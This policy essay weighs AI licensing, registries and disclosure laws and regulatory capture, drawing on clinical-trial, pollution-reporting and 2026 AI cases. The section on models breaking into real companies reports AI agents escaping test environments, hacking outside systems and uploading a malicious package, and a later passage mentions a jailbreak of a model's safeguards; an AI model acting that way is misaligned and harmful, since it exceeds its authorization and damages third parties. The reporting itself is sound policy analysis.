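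Less competition might also mean worse answers. Zhang argues that chatbots compete with one another and with newspapers, search engines and other sources, and that this competition corrects many false or biased answers without a regulator's help. On this view, a licence that reduced the number of competitors would weaken one remedy for the harm it was meant to prevent. The argument is strongest where users can compare answers. Competition does little to stop a model from helping someone make a weapon, because that user has no reason to switch to another model.

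### What open-weight developers can and cannot do

Many companies can offer the same open-weight model and compete on price. A small business can also adapt one for a few thousand dollars instead of paying for its own training run. A rule that ended open release would therefore reduce competition among companies that have never trained a large model.

Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, warned that reporting based on computation could burden open-source projects. The Commerce Department's definition of a company included universities, research centres and any other organised group. But the department believed its threshold was above virtually every model then in use, so the rule was unlikely to burden volunteers. The warning is more relevant to a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which a university could reach.

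An open-weight developer can meet the requirements of a basic registry because it knows the size of its model, the computation it used and the results of its tests. McKernon and colleagues also propose that developers summarise how they monitor a model after release, and an open-weight developer could truthfully answer that it has no means of doing so. But a licence that required such monitoring would effectively ban open release.

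A regulator could instead set conditions that a developer can meet before release, such as providing evidence that a model can't help a beginner make a pathogen even after outsiders have fine-tuned it for that purpose. A developer could try to pass by removing certain biology papers from the training data. Testing would be expensive, because testers would have to spend time and computation trying to restore the missing ability, and their failure would not prove that nobody else could succeed. But the test would at least give open-weight developers a way to comply.

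Some open-weight developers are large companies. Meta and Nvidia have published large models, as have several Chinese companies that an American licensing rule might not cover. An exemption for small companies would therefore leave part of this problem unsolved.

### Whether exempting small companies is enough

The state laws already spare smaller companies most of the burden by reserving the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. This removes the worst case in the table above, in which compliance costs a company 40 per cent of its training budget. It also helps well-funded start-ups that have little revenue yet.

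Critics reply that companies will stay small to avoid the rules. In France, where many employment rules begin at 50 employees, an unusual number of companies have 49. The effect should be weaker for a revenue threshold in AI. If the heavier duties cost $2 million a year and a company keeps 20 per cent of its revenue as profit, it needs another $10 million of annual revenue to cover them, which is 2 per cent of the $500 million threshold. A company that doubles its revenue every year would grow by that much in about ten days.

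A licence requirement gives developers a stronger reason than registration does to keep training runs below the compute threshold. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, halving the computation in a run lowers a model's ability by about 0.12, and the best models gain that much in roughly 77 days. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP could therefore stop just short of 10^26 and lose less ground than it would by waiting 90 days for permission. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that a licence with a long wait would push some developers into smaller runs, which some supporters of licensing might welcome. Registration would not have this effect, because a $67,000 filing costs too little to justify halving a run.

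An exemption also stops helping a company when it starts to challenge the leaders, because it then outgrows the exemption. The exemption doesn't bind customers either, so a bank could still require every supplier to meet the standards for large developers, much as website owners kept using Google when the privacy law made them nervous.

Small companies may also need rules more than large ones, since a company with few assets has little to lose in a lawsuit. Rogers found that safety improved mainly at large manufacturers after the FDA removed its checks, and suggests requiring small ones to buy liability insurance. Insurers would then have reason to check the products and charge careless manufacturers more. This would be harder in AI, since insurers have no record of catastrophic accidents to base prices on, and a high premium would itself be a barrier to entry.

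### Whether common rules build trust in newcomers

Supporters of approval argue that it can help new companies find customers. Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, has made this case with two co-authors. Buyers who can't judge a product themselves tend to choose a famous name, but they have less reason to do so if every product on the market has passed the same test.

Suppose a safe model is worth $100,000 a year to a hospital, and an unsafe one would cost it $300,000. If the hospital thinks a start-up's model is 80 per cent likely to be safe, it should pay at most $20,000 (0.8 × $100,000 − 0.2 × $300,000). For a famous developer's model, which it thinks is 98 per cent likely to be safe, it should pay up to $92,000. If an official test raised its confidence in the start-up's model to 95 per cent, the start-up could charge up to $80,000. The test would be worth up to $60,000 a year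 from this one customer, and a few dozen such customers would cover the $2 million programme.

The example depends on a test reliable enough to change the hospital's decision, and AI regulators don't yet have many tests that reliable. Registration alone would do little to build trust, since it shows only that the developer has filed and can be found.

Evidence from other industries gives this argument little support. Entry by new device makers rose when the FDA dropped approval, but it should have fallen if approval had been attracting customers to them. However, those devices were mature products that doctors already understood, and buyers may depend more on an official test when a product is new. A start-up could also pay an independent auditor to test its model, which would give it some of the same benefit without blocking competitors that chose not to.

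## Whether registries and disclosure have made companies answerable

A registry entry shows that a developer has filed and that officials can find the developer. Accountability also requires the developer to explain its conduct and face consequences for it. Other industries have had compulsory disclosure for decades, and frontier AI developers have had it for about a year.

### From a filed fact to a consequence

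A filing improves what a company does only if the filing is true, someone outside the company reads it closely enough to notice a problem, and that reader, or someone the reader can alert, is able and willing to act. The company then has to change its conduct, not only the wording of its next filing.

Suppose 90 per cent of filings are true, officials notice 90 per cent of the problems in them and pursue 10 per cent of those, and companies correct 90 per cent of the problems pursued. Then about 7 per cent of problems are corrected (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9). Perfectly accurate filings would raise that to only 8 per cent, whereas it would rise to 36 per cent if officials pursued half the problems they notice.

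A company that expects critical readers may change its conduct before it files a disclosure, and a manager who has to calculate an embarrassing figure for the first time may decide to reduce it. Disclosure can therefore work without officials taking any action, but it still needs an audience that the company fears.

### A public register whose fines nobody imposed

Drug companies and universities have often left disappointing trials unpublished, so doctors could think a treatment worked better than it did. A 2007 US law requires the organisations responsible for many trials to post results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. The government took until 2017 to bring in the detailed rule that settled which trials the law covered.

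DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole register in September 2019 and used software to identify the 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 trials (40.9 per cent), late for 964 and not at all for 1,523. The share posted on time had not risen since July 2018. Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018), in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, examined 7,274 trials whose results were due in Europe and found results for 49.5 per cent.

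The American rule allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day for each trial, ten times what New York will charge an AI developer that fails to register. DeVito and colleagues estimate that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion by September 2019. They found no public record of the FDA fining anyone or taking any other action under the rule. The agency told them it wanted "voluntary compliance" and concentrated on riskier trials and repeat offenders.

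The register did much better on the earlier steps. Anyone could download it, and the law held sponsors to their own entries, so a sponsor whose trial looked overdue only because of a wrong date was still in breach. This let a university team read the entries itself and publish a daily online list of overdue trials, organized by sponsor. Outsiders could not do this with the confidential registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed for AI.

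The clearer rule of 2017 probably improved reporting somewhat. *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, 2015) found that under the old rule, sponsors reported only 13.4 per cent of trials within a year. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the later one, because the 2015 study included some trials that the law turned out not to cover. Experience also mattered in the later study. After adjusting for other differences, the quarter of sponsors with the most registered trials had about 12 times the odds of reporting on time that the smallest sponsors had. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate, at 31.4 per cent.

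Frontier AI developers resemble the large, experienced sponsors of clinical trials, and an official with only ten filers can call each one. A complete AI registry is therefore realistic, at least while the threshold stays high. Even a little enforcement may improve compliance considerably. Acceleron Pharma supplied its missing results after the FDA sent it the agency's first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021. This is only one case, but many more of the EU's training-data summaries also appeared once the Commission could impose fines.

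### Toxic releases, and cuts that happened on paper

The Toxics Release Inventory is the usual example of disclosure that worked. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress required American factories to report every year how many pounds of each listed chemical they released. The law set no limit on the releases. The government published the first figures in 1989, and over the following decade reported releases fell by nearly half.

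The emissions figures in the US Toxics Release Inventory affected companies mainly through the journalists, neighbours and investors who read them. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that publicly traded companies in the first set of figures lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day it was published. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen 1997) found that the 40 companies whose share prices had fallen most later cut their reported emissions by more than their competitors did.

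But some of the reported cuts may not have been real. Factories mostly estimated their releases instead of measuring them, so a new formula could lower the total without any change to the plant. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared companies' filings with readings from government air monitors, which did not always show the large drops the companies reported. The filings for lead and nitric acid looked especially doubtful.

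The reporting threshold also made releases appear to fall more than they did. A factory generally has to report a chemical only if it makes or processes at least 25,000 pounds of it a year. Suppose a factory processes 26,000 pounds and releases 2,000, then cuts its processing to 24,900. Its real releases fall by about 4 per cent, to 1,915 pounds, but its reported releases fall to zero. Lori Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that this effect could explain up to 40 per cent of the decline reported in Massachusetts. Tighter air pollution laws passed in 1990 also account for some of the national decline, so disclosure did not cause all of the rest.

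A developer that stopped a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP would drop out of a registry in the same way. But the bigger obstacle to repeating the inventory's success in AI is that no figure in a model registry is as easy to rank. A newspaper could use the inventory to list the ten dirtiest factories in the county, and everyone agreed that fewer pounds were better. In a model registry, training computation measures size, and a test score means little to a reader who doesn't know how hard the test was or how hard the testers tried.

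### California's first eleven months

The legislature meant SB 53, in force since January, to keep public authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers did file; Anthropic, for example, published its framework in December 2025, before the act took effect. But Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) describes what the public gets as "disclosure of intentions", with no verified proof that a company does what it wrote. It points out that the vetoed SB 1047 would have required audits.

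Without audits, California relies partly on employees to expose a false filing. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group that the act protects. The main protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer or contractor who noticed a missing safeguard might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which doesn't cover everyone who works with a company.

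Few people can read the incident reports. Companies must send them to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of the event. The deadline is 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. Under the text of the act on CounselStack, the public can't use records requests to obtain these reports or companies' assessments of the risk from internal use. Officials may share them with the legislature, the Governor or federal agencies, but must first "strongly consider" trade secrets and security. The office's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027, so the public doesn't yet know how many incidents, if any, companies have reported.

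The best-known accusation under the act came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The publication rule had worked up to that point, since an outsider could compare what a company had promised with what it did. But only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, and by early December he appeared not to have sued any developer under SB 53.

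Singer and colleagues, in their Carnegie Endowment assessment of November 2026, judge the act by a more modest aim, producing evidence for later laws. They think California still has to build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the state is hiring some of the expertise it needs. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes all three state laws more harshly, because they don't guarantee that a company's framework is any good.

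### Disclosure when companies choose what to disclose

Voluntary disclosure has been inconsistent. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives companies one point for each of 100 facts they disclose about such things as data, computation, risks and use. The average score was 37 in October 2023 and rose to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers invited companies to submit reports and add facts they hadn't published before. In the 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, the average fell to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

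Some of the fall occurred because the 2025 edition used harder questions and added several companies. The differences between companies are more informative. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business, although IBM's models are much smaller than the leading ones and it has less to hide from competitors. The index measures only whether a company has disclosed something, so a company could get the point for a false answer if the researchers had no way to check it.

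### What outside readers found at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy contains an early warning for when AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a risk report published on 14 August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It added that it was less confident of this than before, SiliconANGLE reported.

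METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and one of its leading indicators implied 1.97. The company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the published "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own warning threshold.

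The public version left out how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold, which a reader could learn only by comparing the two documents. Hardly any disclosure law would have caught this omission. California's act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith, and Anthropic's central estimate really was below two.

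METR also made its own estimate from test scores for unreleased models, internal training records and interviews with staff. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR subjectively attributed roughly 80 per cent of the increase to AI, and confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation.

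Training compute did not cause the change in that last finding, so a registry that recorded only compute would have shown officials nothing unusual. The registry could still have helped if it had also recorded when each model went into internal use. The date when most of Anthropic's staff got access to a model was among METR's most useful facts, because it let the evaluators put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. For a registry to provide this information in time, developers would have to file before internal use.

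Disclosure delays matter more when research speeds up. The public learned of the private estimate on 5 November, 83 days after Anthropic published its report. If the pace of progress had doubled, about five and a half months' progress at the old rate took place in those 83 days. Registry entries that developers correct twice a year could likewise be up to a year's progress behind. ARI's plan would instead require confidential reports on research automation every quarter, and within four business days of a material change.

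METR's access depended on Anthropic's consent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's judgement on trust. An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but the company could still decline to invite another review. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but thinks Congress should subpoena the full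 evidence.

The reviews have had some effect on what Anthropic publishes. In May, METR (2026) released two versions of its review of the company's February report, the second of which accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make to the public text. In November, five days after METR's findings came out, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, to report that it had met its research threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models. METR's findings may not have caused the amendment, because an earlier version of the S-1 had already warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Investors can also sue over a misleading S-1, which gives a company's lawyers a strong reason to prefer the less flattering wording. It is also easier to get a company to correct a document than to change how it trains its models.

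Sometimes a company discloses the problem itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an admission in the same August report. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, but for eleven months, until April 2026, those filters did not run on conversations with contractors. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but it did so about four months after the gap closed. A registry entry listing the model's safeguards could have been accurate about the public product throughout without revealing the gap.

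### When models broke into real companies

Several developers had a more serious failure to explain in 2026. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

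Other companies had similar incidents. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reported that Meta confirmed the intrusion in August. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies' systems. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. METR's home page lists a brief independent investigation of that incident.

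California officials decided that the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a compulsory report, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the act's definition of a reportable incident, a loss of control or a theft of model parameters counts only if it causes death or injury, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. A model that deceives its own developer to get round controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurts nobody can therefore fall outside the definition. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, says that Governor Newsom made a mistake in vetoing SB 1047 and signing the narrower SB 53.

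A reporting threshold based on injury excludes near misses, from which a regulator could learn about a fault before it kills anyone. Aviation authorities collect reports of near collisions for this reason. Including near misses would produce more reports, many of them trivial, and an office with few technical staff could miss the important ones. Legislators could limit the number by requiring a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's system, which a developer can establish without predicting catastrophe.

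A registry of training runs would not have revealed the break-ins, because they depended on how staff had set up a test after training.

| What happened | Whether a training-run registry would show it | What else could |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic had an unreleased model in internal use | Yes, if developers had to file before internal use | The developer's own report |
| Its research sped up about twofold | No, since training computation wasn't the cause | Inspection of internal test scores, and interviews |
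| Filters were off for contractors' chats | No | Inspection of records, or an employee's complaint |
| A test environment was connected to the internet | No | Inspection before the test |
| A model entered another company's systems | No | An incident report, or a complaint from the victim |

A list of developers would have been useful after the first break-in, though. An official could have written to every company on it the same day to ask whether its test environments had a similar fault. Instead, news of the incidents came out company by company over the summer. The benefit is modest while so few companies work at the frontier, because an official could name most of them without a list. It would grow with the industry.

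Proposals in California go well beyond registration. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a statement the Governor of California issued on 18 November, cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their test environments. It sets out recommendations from a state report on which Gillian Hadfield, the registry's best-known advocate, was one of four outside advisers. The state would set minimum safety standards, widen incident reporting and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and it could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The legislature would have to pass most of these measures. The incidents that prompted them came to light mainly through the companies and the press.

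Inspection also has limits, because inspectors can find problems without getting them fixed. ARI argues that a government needs to both test models and examine companies. Tests can show that a model has crossed a danger threshold while its developer did nothing, and examinations can show that a developer never ran its tests. ARI wants a permanent team to examine companies, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. But when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 open warnings against it. They had access to the bank's records and had found many of its weaknesses, but they didn't make it fix them in time.

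## Whether the largest developers would shape the rules in their favour

AI developers could weaken a registry or a licensing authority, much as Silicon Valley Bank helped to loosen the supervision that later failed to make it fix its problems. In 2015 the bank's chief executive asked Congress to raise the asset threshold for the Federal Reserve's stricter rules, and in 2018 Congress raised it from $50 billion to $250 billion. AI developers could also ask for rules so demanding that only they could comply. Scholars call both regulatory capture, which means that an industry steers regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's.

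### How to recognise capture

The classic account is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that industries generally seek regulation and that officials design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. A government can do things for companies that they can't do themselves, such as keeping new competitors out. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since Congress created it in 1938.

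Suppose a licensing rule lets five AI developers charge their combined 200 million customers an extra $5 each per year. Together the customers lose $1 billion a year, and each developer gains $200 million. A developer would be willing to spend $10 million lobbying for such a rule, but no customer would give up an afternoon opposing it to save $5. Legislators would therefore hear mostly from the developers.

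Companies are even better placed to shape rules when they have sincere allies. The economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "Bootleggers and Baptists", after laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because legal shops had to close. The R Street Institute notes in a review that these alliances need not be cynical. A safety campaigner and a large AI company can both want licensing without either deceiving the other.

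*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is more prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and lawmakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to those companies for advice. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that large technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules to shut out competitors. It also predicts pressure from lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who could all ask an AI regulator to protect their incomes.

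Almost any rule benefits some company, so accusations of capture are easy to make. Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, and David Moss of Harvard Business School edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which sets a stricter standard. An accuser has to show:

- what the public interest required, in enough detail for others to dispute it;
- that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted;
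- that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

A rule that happens to suit large companies does not meet the last part of this test, and lobbying that changes nothing does not meet the second. The book also describes "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens the rules instead of using them to keep competitors out.

### What 17 interviews found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked AI policy experts which kind of capture they expected and how companies were trying to bring it about. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024: two with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, six with people from American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, and four with Europeans. Nobody they approached worked for a company developing general-purpose models. The interviewees most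 often named these channels of influence:

| Channel | How it works | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies decide which risks and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives meet officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund researchers or supply their computing | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold unhelpful facts and publicise good ones | 9 |
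| Status | Officials defer to famous executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence the press coverage that officials read | 7 |

Donations and gifts came up as an important channel in only four interviews. These counts don't measure how much a channel changed any law.

Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that rules would be weak or absent, which is the opposite of what Stigler predicted. Only three discussed companies using rules to affect competition. One of them thought AI companies had not yet sold enough to need protection, which was more plausible in early 2024 than it is now. Another thought regulatory barriers did not matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

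A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might want a law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. California's SB 53 partly fits, because several leading developers had published safety frameworks before the act required them.

Companies also lobbied to narrow the EU's AI Act. Cédric O, a former French minister who had co-founded the developer Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. Interviewees described attempts to raise the Act's compute threshold. A tenfold increase would have left the Act covering only two of the 33 models on Epoch's mid-2025 list. A company could therefore greatly weaken a registry by getting its compute threshold raised.

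The sample is small, and Wei and colleagues found some of the experts through referrals. But lobbying figures they cite suggest a similar imbalance. In 2023 industry hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI, and senior European Commission officials held 77 per cent of their registered meetings on AI with industry.

### What companies said and what they paid for

When Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, opponents saw a clear example of Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation for their own benefit. OpenAI's GPT-4 then had few serious competitors, so a licensing requirement would have protected its lead. But TIME reported the following month that OpenAI had been lobbying the EU to lighten the AI Act's burden on its own models. When Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman about a European-style system of prior approval on 8 May 2025, Altman said it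 would be "disastrous".

OpenAI had more competitors by then, and so more to gain from a barrier, which makes the reversal hard to explain if he wanted a licence mainly to keep competitors out. The change of president and growing competition from China may explain it better. He may also have decided that a licence would slow OpenAI too much. His testimony required very little of OpenAI, so it is weaker evidence of what the company wanted than its lobbying and its executives' campaign donations.

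Large developers mostly lobbied against binding rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic asked for changes that would have removed a planned new agency and the state's power to act before any harm occurred, then cautiously supported the amended bill. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in a post on 7 December 2026 that he had drafted several alternative designs for the bill, written most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and telephoned Governor Newsom. He had thought a veto almost certain unless at least one large AI company was neutral. Newsom vetoed the bill anyway.

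After SB 53 became law, Anthropic pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. Amodei believes the company also played a key part in Illinois, where the law requires audits. A company that mainly wanted weak rules would be unlikely to do this, but one that wanted its competitors to bear the same costs might.

New York's RAISE Act is the best example of a law that became weaker after lobbying. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies opposed it, and Governor Hochul negotiated the present limits of $1 million and $3 million. The change satisfies the second part of the stricter test if the higher fines served the public better, which the companies would dispute. It probably satisfies the third, although pressure also came from President Trump,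 who was threatening states that regulated AI.

Campaign funding is further evidence of this. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes most state AI laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, in February 2026. Based on these initial sums, opponents of regulation had at least five times as much to spend.

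### The leaked Anthropic bill

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Axios reported that he repeated the charge of regulatory capture after Amodei published his November 2026 plan. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Sacks has argued that safeguards for advanced systems could burden small companies and independent developers more than large ones.

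Other critics had a different complaint, about a draft federal bill that Politico published on 16 October 2026. Anthropic confirmed that day that it was circulating the text, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

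The Commerce Department would also have found it hard to ban a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the department would have had to make a detailed case to a federal court, which would have decided every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. The judge would have had to consider how a ban would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

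The draft required outside evaluations but let evaluators certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never have set standards for them. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would instead require evaluators to be licensed. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. The draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. But Hashim found the draft's rules on company security, escapes from containment and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

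Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the text put the company's published framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that people who circulate a bill are normally understood to be asking for what is in it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on 20 October that Anthropic had promised to revise the draft.

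In his December post, Amodei accepted responsibility for the mistakes. He wrote that his team should not have assembled a complete document and that its language overriding state laws was too broad. He admitted that he had never read the document, and said that in a serious attempt to pass a bill he would have read every word twice. 凤凰网 reports that the post drew almost 1.9 million views and widespread criticism. One user asked why the head of a private AI company was designing American law, and others suspected him of trying to hold back open-source competitors.

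### Whether asking for rules and resisting them can both be capture

An accusation of capture is uninformative if both supporting and opposing a rule count as proof of it. Accusers can make it testable by specifying whether they mean that a company wants to keep competitors out or that it wants weak rules. A company that wants to keep competitors out should favour costs that fall more heavily on them and resist exemptions for small developers. A company that wants weak rules should favour high thresholds, lenient auditors and a federal law that overrides stricter state laws. The same company can do both, so the test works best on each clause of a proposal separately.

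Anthropic's framework exempts developers below its revenue and spending thresholds, which counts against the charge that it is meant to keep out start-ups. The complaint that it would disadvantage open-weight developers is harder to dismiss, because some are large enough to be covered and none can maintain a model's safeguards once its weights are released.

The leaked draft is better evidence for the second charge. Self-certified evaluators would have made compliance cheaper for Anthropic's competitors too, so that clause would be a poor barrier to entry. Together with the override of state laws, it would have subjected Anthropic to weaker enforcement than it publicly asks for. Congress has not passed the draft, so under the stricter test it is evidence of attempted influence but not yet of capture.

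Those who accuse large developers of seeking rules that favour them can have interests of their own. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies and investors that make this accusation, including Andreessen Horowitz, because it helps them argue against rules they would have to obey. Sacks may still be right about the cost to small developers, which people can check without knowing his motives or Amodei's.

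### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

The US government's most forceful intervention in the AI market so far was against a leading developer, Anthropic. The immediate cause was a flaw in a model's safeguards, but the government and the company had been on bad terms for months. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had become the first American company that the Department of War labelled a "supply chain risk", and the two were still in court. Anthropic also supported Democratic candidates.

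Officials sent mixed signals about how dangerous Anthropic's models were. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and restricted access to it, Sacks played down the danger. He said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and praised OpenAI for releasing it widely. On 2 June the President signed the order that made pre-release review voluntary. The order's review period had reportedly shrunk from 90 days to 30 after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

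Anthropic released Fable 5 soon afterwards, without waiting for the government to set up the new review. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department told the company by letter to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those it employed. The department cited national security but gave no specific details, according to a company statement reproduced in Willison (2026). Because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

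The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. It argued that the flaw was narrow, that other models on the market posed the same risks, and that the flaw did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, but the public still could not see the evidence behind it.

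Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among several technology leaders who had raised security concerns that week, according to a Reuters source cited in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). The Wall Street Journal found that his warning had prompted the letter, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) reported that Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak and that Jassy had alerted the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

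Amazon develops its own models and so competes with Anthropic, but it also stood to lose money from the shutdown as an investor and cloud supplier. A plan to damage a competitor is therefore not the most likely explanation, and warning officials about a flaw is different from asking them to ban a product. Still, the episode shows that a competitor with access to senior officials could start such a process in private, and that the developer might not learn what the competitor had told the officials.

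The government reversed its decision in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day. The 18 days are about 5 per cent of a model's commercial life if a better one replaces it after a year. Foreign customers had another reason to worry, because the EU had lost access to Mythos only days after obtaining it.

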